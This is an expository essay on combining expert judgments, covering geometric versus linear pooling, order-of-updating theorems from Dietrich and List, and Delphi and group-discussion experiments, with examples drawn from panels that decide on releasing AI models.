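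Yang uses a thought experiment to argue that a decision-maker should want the order to matter. Alice and Bob advise on whether a disease outbreak is absent, mild or severe. Alice assigns these probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, while Bob is certain that the outbreak is severe. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. A decision-maker who sees only these final opinions, and regards the two advisers as similarly credible, should be equally confident in both. One who saw the original opinions knows that Alice gave an outbreak only a 10% chance and should trust her less. With equal initial weights, averaging the original opinions and then updating gives a probability of about 0.09 for mild and 0.91 for severe.

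The weights already allow for the possibility that Alice was merely unlucky and something with a 10% chance happened. They move by a factor of ten because the outbreak was ten times as probable on Bob's view as on Alice's. A stronger objection than bad luck is that the argument depends on exactly one of them being right. If both are partly right, an outbreak that surprised Alice does not show that her view of its severity is worthless.

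Geometric pooling gives no answer for Alice and Bob, because every possibility gets zero credence from at least one of them. Small changes to their opinions fix this, for example if Alice gives the three possibilities credences of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and Bob gives them 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Geometric pooling then gives mild a credence of 0.24 in either order, whereas linear pooling gives it 0.10 if the decision-maker averages first and 0.46 if the experts update first. The order doesn't affect the geometric result because geometric pooling gives Bob no extra weight for having expected an outbreak.

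Yang proposes a weaker axiom, under which the order should make no difference if the experts agreed beforehand on the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out. They must then also have agreed on how probable the evidence was, so its arrival can't count against one of them more than another. If Alice and Bob had both given "no outbreak" a probability of 0.4, and disagreed only about mild and severe, news of an outbreak would not have changed their relative credibility.

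This weaker axiom is compatible with averaging. Yang considers rules under which the decision-maker never chooses against the experts' unanimous advice and values an option more highly when every expert does. If the decision-maker's preferences between two options also never depend on circumstances in which both have the same outcome, only linear pooling satisfies the axiom. If order must never make any difference, the only rules that respect unanimity in these two ways are dictatorships, where the decision-maker always adopts the same expert's beliefs. Geometric pooling avoids dictatorship because it doesn't always follow unanimous advice, which is why it led Acme's board to decline a bet that every member wanted to accept.

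The two orders differ in Yang's example because the decision-maker in update-then-aggregate does not see the experts' priors. A secretary who has kept those priors can let the reviewers update first and still apply the adjusted weights afterwards, getting 0.79 in the running case. The adjustment requires a record of the members' priors, and a panel that aggregates first has to keep one.

### The dispute over geometric pooling

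Geometric pooling can combine the priors of people who share all their evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether it is also a good way to learn from people who have different evidence. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, argue that it can be. Their standard is a "supra-Bayesian", who treats other people's announced opinions as evidence and updates on them by Bayes' rule. In their model, everyone starts with the same prior, and each person privately learns that certain possibilities are false and then announces a credence for every remaining possibility. They prove that geometric pooling with non-zero weights summing to one gives exactly the credences that the supra-Bayesian would reach from everyone's evidence together. Linear pooling does so only if everyone has learned the same thing.

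Their theorem applies directly to the example of the mismatched versions. The original form asked only about danger, and two answers of 0.5 didn't give any pooling rule enough information to tell whether the model was safe. Suppose the form instead lists all four combinations of old and new model and old and new filter, again with even chances, and the engineers have updated both. A splits the probability equally between the two combinations with a new model, and B splits it equally between the two with a new filter. Both give a credence above zero only to the combination of new model and new filter, so geometric pooling gives it a credence of 1 and the panel learns that the model is safe. Averaging still puts danger at 0.5. Geometric pooling rules out any combination to which either member gives zero, which is usually considered a defect, but here it lets the panel combine what A and B know.

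Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, raise three objections. First, the result is not special to the geometric rule. Harmonic pooling, which divides the product of two probabilities by their sum and then rescales, gives the same answer in these cases. Second, if the two people have different priors, geometric pooling combines the priors as well as the evidence, and someone might want to use a colleague's evidence but keep their own prior. Third, a person who announces a credence for every possibility has in effect announced their evidence, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence directly.

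The objection about priors matters less for a panel than for an individual, because a panel has no prior of its own to protect. The last objection is strong. In the version example, everyone can infer from A's zeros that the engineers updated the model, but A could have said so directly. When a panel doesn't ask members for their evidence, the usual reason is that it is confidential. A detailed form would not help then, because a member who filled it in honestly would disclose the evidence.

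Pettigrew and Weisberg also examine a more limited report, in which each person gives only their credences about an underlying rate. Two people with the same prior each toss the same coin 100 times. One sees 70 heads and the other 30, and they tell each other their credences about the coin's bias. Their total evidence is 100 heads in 200 tosses. Geometric pooling gives the credences that 50 heads in 100 tosses would support, which reflects the right proportion of heads but only half the sample size. Averaging produces a distribution with two peaks, near 30% and 70%, and little in between. The same would happen if two reviewers each put a harmful request to a model 100 times, with the same split in results, and reported their credences about how often it complies.

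Multiplicative pooling recovers the whole sample only the first time it is used. Suppose the two people toss once each, pool, toss again and pool again. One sees a head and then a tail, and the other sees two tails. After the first pooling, each person's opinion already reflects both first tosses, so the second pooling counts them twice. The result matches two heads in six tosses, when there was actually one head in four. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion at one in four, but gives the four tosses the weight of two. A panel that pools after every round of discussion therefore has a reason to prefer geometric pooling even if the members' evidence is private.

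Members could also compensate for the lost evidence in advance. If A and B know that the secretary will take the geometric mean of their odds, each can square the likelihood ratio of their private finding and report odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The panel then reaches the correct 16 to 1. Pettigrew and Weisberg arrive at this remedy in explaining simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven. Simulated agents who tossed a coin privately and then pooled their opinions geometrically became more accurate if they overreacted to their own tosses than if they followed Bayes' rule. In a group of 50, geometric pooling shrinks each agent's evidence to a fiftieth of its size, so overreaction partly restores it. The best policy is to treat each toss as 50 tosses. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's version with five agents, the kind of overreaction they tested did not help.

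So how members should update depends on how the panel will pool their judgments. The remedy of exaggerating updates is hard to use on a real panel because members would have to report credences they don't hold and exaggerate only in response to evidence that nobody else has.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider a different kind of order, the order in which someone consults other people. Suppose a reader is 40% confident that a candidate will win an election and then finds a columnist who says 80%. Multiplicative pooling treats the columnist's odds of 4:1 as a likelihood ratio, which raises the reader's odds from 2:3 to 8:3, or about 73%. The reader then adjusts related opinions to fit the new probability, while keeping the same view of what would follow if the candidate won or lost. This second step is called Jeffrey conditionalization, after the philosopher Richard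 Jeffrey.

Suppose the reader also consults a second columnist, about another candidate whose prospects are linked to the first's. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's worked example, the reader starts at 50% on the second candidate and the columnist says 60%. With multiplicative pooling, the reader ends at about 76% for the first candidate and 72% for the second, whichever column comes first. Splitting the difference with each columnist would leave the second candidate at 59% or 63%, depending on the order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplicative pooling is the only rule whose results never depend on the order, among rules that treat both parties alike, give results that change without jumps, keep two people at one half if both start there, and respond in the expected direction when one person's credence rises.

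Requiring that the timing of public evidence not matter thus leads to geometric pooling, while requiring that the order of consulting experts not matter leads to multiplicative pooling. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue for the multiplicative rule only when the people consulted are equally competent and well informed and the order ought not to matter. A reader who multiplied two columnists' probabilities would still be misled if both columnists had read the same poll.

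### When nobody knows how reliable the members are

Panels that judge advanced AI systems often have no record of how good their members are at it. This matters most for multiplicative pooling, which accepts each member's reading of their own evidence without adjustment. *Bayesian group belief* makes accepting those readings an explicit axiom, partly because the other members may have no opinion about evidence they have never seen. Suppose ten reviewers each report a private finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, but all are overconfident and the true ratio is 2. Starting from even odds, the correct result is about 1,000 to 1, but multiplication gives about a million to 1. Averaging gives 4 to 1, which is far too low but can't amplify the members' overconfidence.

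Hidden dependence does similar damage. If nine language models each reported odds of 4 to 1, multiplying those odds would give 262,144 to 1. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that its nine-judge panels were worth roughly two independent votes, and two independent findings of 4 to 1 support only 16 to 1.

Baccelli and Stewart's result is also fragile because it assumes that nobody ever learns anything false. If B has misread the filter's version number, the detailed form and the geometric rule will make the panel permanently certain that a dangerous model is safe. The ordinary average would have stayed at 0.5. A panel that can't rule out such mistakes should not let its members enter probabilities of zero.

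The argument from track records holds up better because the committee starts without knowing which members are reliable and uses evidence to find out. It still needs recorded predictions and enough cases to separate skill from luck. Weighting members by track record also rewards them for predicting test results, which reflects good judgment about danger only if the tests are good. A reviewer who correctly expects a model to pass a weak test gains weight even if the model is unsafe.

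Yang describes a cautious alternative for a decision-maker who cannot settle on weights, and it also satisfies the weaker axiom. The decision-maker keeps a range of possible weights and judges each option by the weights that make it look worst. If each reviewer in the running case might deserve anything from a quarter to three quarters of the weight, the revised credences of 0.5 and 0.9 give a credence in danger between 0.6 and 0.8, and someone considering release would use 0.8. Yang argues that a decision-maker who dislikes uncertainty has more reason for caution when only the final credences are visible, because it is then harder to tell why the experts disagree.

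Sharing the evidence itself solves part of the problem. If Reviewer B describes the alarming behavior, Reviewer A can try to reproduce it and form a separate view of how much it proves. The panel then doesn't have to rely on B's estimate of how strong the evidence is, though A's judgment will no longer be independent of B's.

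## Panels that vote yes or no

The secretary in the running case combined credences, but many panels give only yes-or-no verdicts. The EU's scientific panel votes for or against sending an alert. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as graders, three models each mark an answer correct or incorrect, and the majority label becomes the panel's.

A vote doesn't record how close each member was to voting the other way. Suppose three reviewers all put the probability that a model is dangerous at 0.2, and each votes yes only above 0.5. They vote 3 to 0 that it is not dangerous. The positive test from the running case multiplies their odds by 9, which would raise all three to 0.69 and reverse the vote. Three reviewers who started at 0.05 would have cast the same votes, but the test would have raised them only to 0.32. A secretary who has only the tally can't tell which panel voted,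 and so can't work out whether the test should change the verdict. A panel that records only its votes therefore can't really aggregate first and update later on this kind of evidence.

Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, study a simpler kind of information, in which the panel learns for certain that one of the claims it votes on is true. Even then, if the claims are linked, the verdict can depend on whether the panel updates before or after aggregating its judgments.

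### Voting on linked claims

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine yes/no verdicts on several connected claims. Those claims and their negations make up the agenda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* introduces the subject with a court of three judges, an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it.

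| | Contract forbade it | Defendant did it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge on a panel can apply the law correctly and the majority verdicts can still contradict it. The same can happen with panels of AI models. If three of the jurors in *Reasoning Jury* each flag a different step in a piece of reasoning, all three think the reasoning is faulty, but a majority clears every step. Such splits may partly explain why majority voting caught only 38% to 63% of what it should have on the experiment's four mixed panels. However, its flags were more often correct than those of the two other methods tried.

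The court's result also depends on which question it takes first. *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* examines decision-makers who decide linked claims one at a time and let earlier decisions constrain later ones. If the judges vote first on the contract and the action, the defendant is liable. If they vote first on liability and then on the contract, the defendant is not liable, and the court has to hold that the action never happened, although two judges think it did. Under some conditions, groups can't avoid this path-dependence.

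### Learning that a claim is true

Comparing the two orders requires a revision operator, a rule that turns a set of verdicts and a newly learnt claim into a new set of verdicts. One natural operator accepts the new claim and changes as few other verdicts as consistency allows. It needs a tie-breaker when two options change equally few verdicts.

Dietrich and List's example has three members judge three claims: p, "if p then q", and q. In their climate version, p is the claim that atmospheric carbon dioxide is above 407 parts per million, and q is the claim that the Arctic ice will melt by 2050. They treat the conditional as a claim about a real connection between p and q, so a member can accept p and q but reject the conditional. Nobody can consistently accept p and the conditional but reject q. All three members start by rejecting p, and then learn that it is true.

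| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No → Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 2 | No → Yes | Yes | No → Yes |
| Member 3 | No → Yes | No | No |
| Members revise, then vote | Yes | No | Yes |
| Members vote, then the panel revises | No → Yes | No | No |

Only Member 2 has to change anything besides p. This member could either drop the conditional or accept q. The tie-breaker favors accepting q, so q gets a majority. If the panel votes first, it rejects all three claims. When it then learns p, it doesn't have to change anything else, because it has already rejected the conditional, so it still rejects q.

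Suppose an AI review panel is deciding whether to block a model's release. Let p be "this model can find serious software flaws on its own" and q be "this model is too dangerous to release". The conditional is "any model that can find such flaws on its own is too dangerous to release". Member 1 already wants to block the model for a different reason, its detailed advice on biological weapons. Member 2 would block any model that can find serious flaws but thinks this one can't. Member 3 thinks the model is safe to release whether or not it can find them. A new test then shows that it can. If the members revise their judgments and then vote, they block the release by 2 to 1. If they voted before the test and the secretary revises the panel's verdicts afterward, the release goes ahead, because the panel had rejected the conditional, the only rule linking the test result to the release decision.

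The tally in the second case doesn't record that Members 1 and 2 had different reasons to block the model, so it can't show that the test led them to agree. Revising first is awkward in a different way, because the developer will hear both that the model is too dangerous to release and that its ability to find flaws is not enough to make it too dangerous.

### Why a different threshold does not help

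Dietrich and List call an aggregation rule dynamically rational if both orders always give the same verdicts, which makes this property the yes/no counterpart of external Bayesianity. Their first theorem is about uniform quota rules, which accept a claim if at least a fixed number of members accept it. Majority voting is one of these rules, and so is a two-thirds requirement. No uniform quota rule short of unanimity is dynamically rational if two conditions hold:

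- The agenda contains three or more claims that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be.
- The revision method always accepts the news, changes nothing if the news was already among the accepted claims, and never turns complete and consistent verdicts into incomplete or inconsistent ones.

For example, suppose the three judges learn from a document that the contract did forbid the action. If the court has already voted, its verdicts stay the same, because the majority already held that the contract forbade it. If the judges revise before voting, Judges 1 and 2 change nothing, but Judge 3 must accept that the contract forbade the action, and must then either find the defendant liable or conclude that the defendant didn't do it. The first choice creates a majority for liability, and the second creates a majority against the claim that the defendant did it.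 Either way, the court's verdicts differ from those it reached by voting first.

Dietrich and List construct the same pattern in their proof for every threshold above one half and below unanimity. Lower thresholds fail because they can make a panel accept both a claim and its negation. The court's majority verdicts were inconsistent from the start, but the problem also arises in the p and q example, where the majority verdicts are consistent at every stage. The theorem doesn't require collective verdicts to be consistent.

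Their second theorem covers all voting rules that meet five conditions. If the agenda and the revision method are as before, no such rule is dynamically rational.

| Condition | What it requires | What a panel loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for any complete and consistent verdicts the members might hold | Some disagreements leave the panel without a result |
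| Non-imposition | The result is not the same whatever the members think | The votes make no difference |
| Monotonicity | Extra support never overturns a claim the panel accepts | A member could defeat a claim by coming to agree with it |
| Non-oligarchy | The panel does not simply accept what every member of some fixed group accepts | Members outside the group have no say, and any dispute inside it leaves the panel undecided |
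| Systematicity | The result on each claim depends only on the votes on that claim, by one standard for all claims | Votes on other claims can affect the result, or some claims need more support than others |

Dropping any one condition makes dynamic rationality possible in at least some cases, but Dietrich and List regard most of the resulting rules as contrived. One rule gives up systematicity by requiring unanimity for some claims and a single vote for others. It works only if members revise their judgments in an odd way. In the AI illustration, members who learn that the model can find software flaws would have to conclude that it is too dangerous to release and also reject the rule linking that ability to that conclusion. Even Member 3, who saw no danger, would have to do this.

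Requiring unanimity for every claim violates the non-oligarchy condition, and on some agendas it can make updating before or after aggregation give the same result. However, a panel of 60 experts that needed all 60 votes would seldom decide anything.

Relaxing universal domain is more promising. Majority voting is dynamically rational if more than half the members always agree on every claim. It can also work if the claims can be ordered so that each member accepts one unbroken stretch of them, because the majority verdicts then match the same member's verdicts before and after the news. A panel's members might hold such opinions, but its rules can't guarantee it.

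Many regulators would also want the panel's verdicts to be complete and consistent. Dietrich and List show that if the rule must also handle every combination of members' verdicts, the only systematic rule left for practically all standard agendas is to adopt the verdicts of one fixed member.

### Voting only on the premises

The solution that Dietrich and List take most seriously is premise-based voting, in which the panel votes on the basic claims and derives the rest by logic. The court would vote that the contract forbade the action and that the defendant did it, then find the defendant liable.

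The members also have to revise their verdicts on the premises first and then derive the conclusion. When the document about the contract arrives, Judge 3 changes only the verdict on the contract, still holds that the defendant did it, and concludes that the defendant is liable. The court now finds the defendant liable whether the update comes before or after the vote. The order doesn't matter in general either, because on any single premise the news either changes nobody's verdict or brings everyone to the same answer, and the voting rule only has to adopt any unanimous answer. Both orders therefore give the same verdicts on the premises, and so the same conclusions.

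This solution has several drawbacks. The court finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges originally disagreed. The solution also works only if the premises settle the conclusion, and in the AI illustration they don't. A majority rejects the rule that finding flaws makes a model too dangerous, but the model could still be too dangerous for some other reason. Both orders give the same result only because neither gives a verdict on release. To reach a verdict, the panel would have to include among its premises every possible ground for blocking a model, such as help with biological weapons.

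The most worrying drawback of premise-based revision for an oversight panel is that the panel can learn that a conclusion is true without accepting it. Suppose a panel has derived that a model is safe from its verdicts on the model's abilities and safeguards, and the model then causes serious harm. Unless the panel's rules specify which premise the incident refutes, the panel can go on deriving that the model is safe. Dietrich and List leave open how serious the weaker conditions on revision are. They may be tolerable for a court that learns new facts about a contract, but much of the evidence about deployed AI models comes from incidents like this one.

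Someone also has to decide which claims are the premises. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, warn that the result depends on this choice, and that there may be no clear way to make it for complex systems such as the economy or the climate. There is often no clear way to make it for AI models either. A verdict on a model's safeguards depends on what the model can do, and tests of what it can do depend on whether the safeguards were on.

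Linked numerical estimates have a similar problem. In one example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and each expert's GDP estimate equals the product of their other two. Multiplying the median estimates of output per worker and number of workers gives a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging the estimates also gives inconsistent figures.

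### Probabilities and common ground

*Consensus in Motion* responds to the impossibility theorems with a positive result. It replaces yes/no verdicts with probabilities and relaxes universal domain by considering only groups that start with a "common ground", a set of claims to which all members give the same non-zero probabilities. If the group learns only claims from this set, or their negations, averaging the members' probabilities before updating gives the same result as averaging them afterwards.

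In the paper's example, three people each give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that an aging population is straining health care and pensions. They disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies to attract skilled workers, giving probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. They then learn that the first claim is true. Their probabilities for the second become 0.86, 0.71 and 0.43, which average 0.67, and updating their original average also gives 0.67. They had also agreed on a probability of 0.4 that current tax revenue is sufficient. When they learn that it isn't, the result is 0.75 whether they update before or after averaging.

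The paper attributes the impossibility theorems to the lack of such a common ground, but Dietrich and List's own example suggests this is only part of the explanation. All three members rejected p before they learnt it, so they agreed about it as fully as a yes/no vote can show, yet the verdict still depended on whether they updated before or after aggregating. Using probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts therefore matters too.

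The common ground is also hard to find in practice, and Reviewers A and B lack it. A panel is more likely to have it when judging something such as a hardware component with a known failure rate, where members agree on how often the component fails and disagree only about what would happen after a failure.

### Writing the order into the rules

When a panel votes on linked claims, no ordinary voting rule makes the order of updating and voting irrelevant, so the panel has to fix the order in advance. Dietrich and List describe two ways to do so. In the "ex-ante approach", the panel votes once at the start and derives every later verdict from that vote. In the "ex-post approach", it votes once after all the evidence is in. Neither suits a panel that receives evidence indefinitely. An ex-ante panel would still be applying its first vote long after its members had changed their minds, and an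 ex-post panel would have no verdict until some arbitrary cut-off.

A standing panel on AI would probably do better to vote again after each important piece of evidence and to define "important" in its rules. Its new verdicts would not always follow logically from its earlier ones, but each new vote would draw on the members' separate reasons, which the old tally left out. If reconvening is too slow, members could vote in advance, with votes that depend on evidence they expect. Member 2 could have written "release, but block if the test finds that the model can do this", and the secretary would have had the 2 to 1 majority for blocking on the day the result arrived.

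## Experiments with human panels: Delphi rounds and open discussion

The theorems on pooling and voting apply to members who revise their judgments correctly. Since the early 1950s, researchers have tested what people on panels actually do. They typically collect private estimates, let the participants share figures or reasons or simply talk, and then collect estimates again. The exchange helped if the average of the new estimates is closer to the truth than the average of the old ones. The participants learn only what the others think or know, so these experiments test the effect of sharing rather than the timing of public evidence.

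### The Delphi method

The Delphi method came out of Cold War planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) describe giving a group of experts a series of detailed questionnaires, with controlled feedback of opinion in between. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four of the seven were economists. The first answers, given anonymously, ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

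The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Each member answers the question privately.
2. The organizer sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half of them.
3. Each member privately answers again, and the organizer may repeat the feedback for several rounds.
4. The organizer takes the median or average of the last answers as the group's answer.

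*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organizer invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the responses to defend or reconsider it. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives the reasons for the design. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people. Controlled feedback keeps out talk that has more to do with members' own interests than with the question. Using a statistic to summarize the final answers gives members less reason to conform, because the group can produce an answer without agreeing.

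The experts' bomb estimates started a hundredfold apart and ended about twofold apart, but nobody could check whether they had converged on the right number. Dalkey needed questions with known answers to find out whether the method makes groups more accurate.

### Almanac questions

Dalkey recruited students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, and asked them questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They didn't know the answers but could make an informed guess. Between rounds they normally saw only the median and quartiles of the group's answers. After this feedback, the group's median improved on 89 of 220 questions, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. None of the eleven groups got worse on more questions than it improved on. The improvements were small, though, compared with how much the answers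 converged.

It is not obvious why exchanging estimates without reasons would make a panel more accurate. Suppose five members estimate 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100, and each moves halfway to the median of 30. Their new estimates are 20, 25, 30, 45 and 65. The median is still 30, but the mean has fallen from 44 to 37. That is an improvement only if the true answer is below 40.5, and convergence alone gives no reason to expect that.

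Dalkey's explanation starts with the "holdouts", who kept their first answers and tended to be more accurate than the people who changed theirs. When the others moved towards the group, the average therefore moved towards the holdouts, and usually towards the truth. This accounted for only part of the gain. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth also tended to move more, so they seem to have had some idea that their first answers were poor.

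Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy after feedback than before it. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so close agreement suggested accuracy. In the second round, the same spread went with a larger error. An authority that receives a Delphi panel's final figures should therefore not treat agreement among them like agreement among people who haven't seen each other's answers. The first-round spread is a better warning of error, and the organizer only has to keep a record of it.

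More rounds don't always improve accuracy. In an experiment with four rounds, the answers were most accurate in the second and then got worse. When a group began very close to the truth, any change was likely to make its answer worse. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round on such questions if organizers could identify them. He also found that members' ratings of their own competence, combined into a group rating, usefully indicated the group's accuracy. The biggest gain in the series came when 30 students gave a low, middle and high figure for each question instead of a single number. The median improved on ten questions and got worse on one, but there was no control group.

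Dalkey also compared questionnaires with conversation. Ten graduate students at RAND formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by questionnaire and ten by discussion. The questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 of the 20 questions, which could easily have happened by chance. Dalkey reports a stronger result from an experiment by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Compared with teams that worked however they liked, Delphi teams were more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on 2. Campbell then asked the teams to discuss some of the forecasts face to face. The Delphi teams made 7 of 9 forecasts worse, but the other teams improved 6 of 9.

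Dalkey concluded from these results that discussion usually makes group estimates worse, but called for more experiments. Later experiments do not support such a general conclusion.

### The record by 1999

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed earlier experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures, so its particular rules may matter less than having some rules. The 12-to-2 result is good evidence that Delphi usually helps, but it doesn't show that Delphi helps much, because a count of studies gives a narrow win the same weight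 as a wide one.

Rowe and Wright also doubted that the experiments had tested the method as its inventors conceived it. Experimenters had not properly controlled the panelists' expertise, the nature of the task or the type of feedback. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that the few validation studies often left out the relevant conditions. Sackman (1974) had argued in *Delphi Assessment*, a RAND report, that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had established its principles. Rowe and Wright were more hopeful and thought that an ideal Delphi might do better than the laboratory versions.

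One uncontrolled feature was whether members saw one another's reasons. In one of Dalkey's experiments, students whose answers lay outside the middle half wrote down their reasons, and the organizers sent the whole group a summary. This group improved no more than one that saw only numbers. But Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, cite a 1974 experiment by Best in which a Delphi group that received reasons and statistics was more accurate than one that received only statistics. They also cite a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which either kind of feedback was better than none. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that panelists give too little weight to other people's views, and that detailed reasoning is the best clue to the truth.

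Dalkey's null result may be partly due to the questions, since few students can have had a good reason for their estimate of the number of telephones in Africa. But a reviewer who has seen a model do something alarming has a reason for their judgment that colleagues can examine. If one member knows the model's version and another knows its safety filter's version, and these facts matter only in combination, a summary of the members' estimates may convey neither fact.

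### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion to a procedure much like Delphi. Experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then compare and discuss their answers, and each privately gives a new estimate. A formula combines these final estimates, so the experts never have to agree.

Discussion can make each expert more accurate while making their errors more alike, and averaging does not cancel errors that everyone shares. A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If n members have equally large errors with a correlation of r, the expected squared error of their average is

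(one member's expected squared error) × (r + (1 − r) / n)

With five members and no correlation, the multiplier is 0.20. If discussion raised the correlation to 0.3, the multiplier would rise to 0.44, and each member's squared error would have to fall by more than half to offset the increase. But experts who have read the same papers are not independent even before discussion. If discussion raised their correlation from 0.3 to 0.4, the multiplier would rise from 0.44 to 0.52, and each member's squared error would have to fall by only about 15%.

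*Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examines this trade-off using forecasts of geopolitical events. The loss of independence was "relatively modest", and the gain in group accuracy compensated for it. These forecasts are closer to an oversight panel's work than almanac questions are, because nobody can look up the answer when making the estimate. Unlike many judgments about dangerous AI, though, they eventually get an answer.

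### Better members and better averages

Gürçay and colleagues gave University of Pennsylvania students 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building. Some answered each question twice on their own. Others answered, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then privately answered again. The students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question, but those who chatted improved on 75% of them. Paying people for the group's accuracy instead of their own did not change that share.

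These scores are for individuals, and the group's average did not do nearly as well. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, reanalyzed the data from these chats and found that discussion had brought the average closer to the truth in 55% of cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the right answer is 150 and two people say 100 and 200. Each is off by 50, but their average is exactly right. If discussion moves them to 135 and 155, both are much more accurate, but their average is now 145, slightly worse than before.

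*Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) reports both patterns in one experiment. At science festivals in 11 French towns, 1,958 people in 33 groups worked on a problem alone for five minutes and then discussed it with the people sitting around them. When asked how many elevators the Empire State Building has (73), nearly everyone first guessed too low. Discussion raised the answers and improved the average in all six groups. On the number of goals scored in the 2010 World Cup (145), discussion cut the typical person's error from 96 to 52, mainly by removing extreme answers. The average improved in two groups and got worse in the other two.

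Logic problems produced much larger gains. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell. Before the discussion, 12% of people answered correctly, and afterwards 84% did. On this problem and a similar arithmetic puzzle, the number of groups with a correct majority rose from 2 out of 13 to all 13.

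Anyone who sees the solution to such a problem can prove it to a neighbor, so one correct person can convert a group. Some findings about AI models can also be demonstrated. If a reviewer has a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, the other members can try it. The probability that someone will misuse the model next year can't be demonstrated this way, and is more like the World Cup question. Mercier and Claidière also tried questions with no correct answer, such as how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work, but drew no strong conclusions from them. Whether a risk is acceptable is partly a question of this kind.

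A large panel can allow discussion and still keep some independence by splitting into small groups. *Crowds within crowd found to outperform 'wisdom of the crowd'* (Yirka, 2018) describes an experiment in which Navajas and colleagues tried this with a crowd of 5,180 at a TED event in Buenos Aires. People first answered questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Then 280 groups of five had a minute to agree on each answer. The average of the groups' answers was 49.2% more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first answers. Combining as few as four groups' answers was more accurate than combining those of thousands of individuals.

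A mistake that one group of five accepts cannot spread to the other groups. The 60 members of the EU's scientific panel could use the same design by discussing a question in 12 groups and then combining the 12 results. However, one-minute discussions about the Eiffel Tower are weak evidence of how well experts would assess a safety file.

### Answering before talking

In all the successful designs above, people answered alone before they heard from anyone else. Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, tested how much that matters by having people make judgments in pairs. When partners had not first made independent estimates, discussion greatly harmed accuracy on every type of task, because it limited the range of answers they considered. When they had, discussion beat averaging on tasks with a wide range of possible answers, because it helped people catch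 egregious errors, and did about as well as averaging on tasks where the range had natural limits.

This may explain some of the poor results for open discussion in the older studies. Dalkey told the face-to-face groups to begin by choosing a leader and listing what they knew, and did not ask them for private estimates. These groups therefore differed from the Delphi groups in two ways, and the lack of private estimates could have caused the harm that Dalkey attributed to discussion.

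Probability estimates must lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that panel members who have already written theirs down will neither gain nor lose much by discussing them. Very small probabilities might be an exception. One reviewer could put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and a difference that large may well reflect an egregious error that discussion would find.

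Once people have committed to an answer, a lot depends on who changes theirs. Gürçay and colleagues propose a simple model in which a person's second estimate is a weighted average of their first estimate and the group's median. The weight on their first estimate is the share of the group they expect to outperform. In a group of ten, someone who expects to outperform seven of the others moves 30% of the way to the median.

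If people behave like this, discussion gives more weight to confident members. Suppose Reviewers A and B from the running case, with credences of 0.1 and 0.5, talk before the secretary averages. If B is sure and A is not, A might move to 0.4, and the average would rise from 0.30 to 0.45. If A is the confident one, B might move to 0.2, and the average would fall to 0.15. The panel gains if the confident reviewer knew more. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions in 211 teams and found that discussion improved on the average of the first answers when the better-informed members were also the more confident ones.

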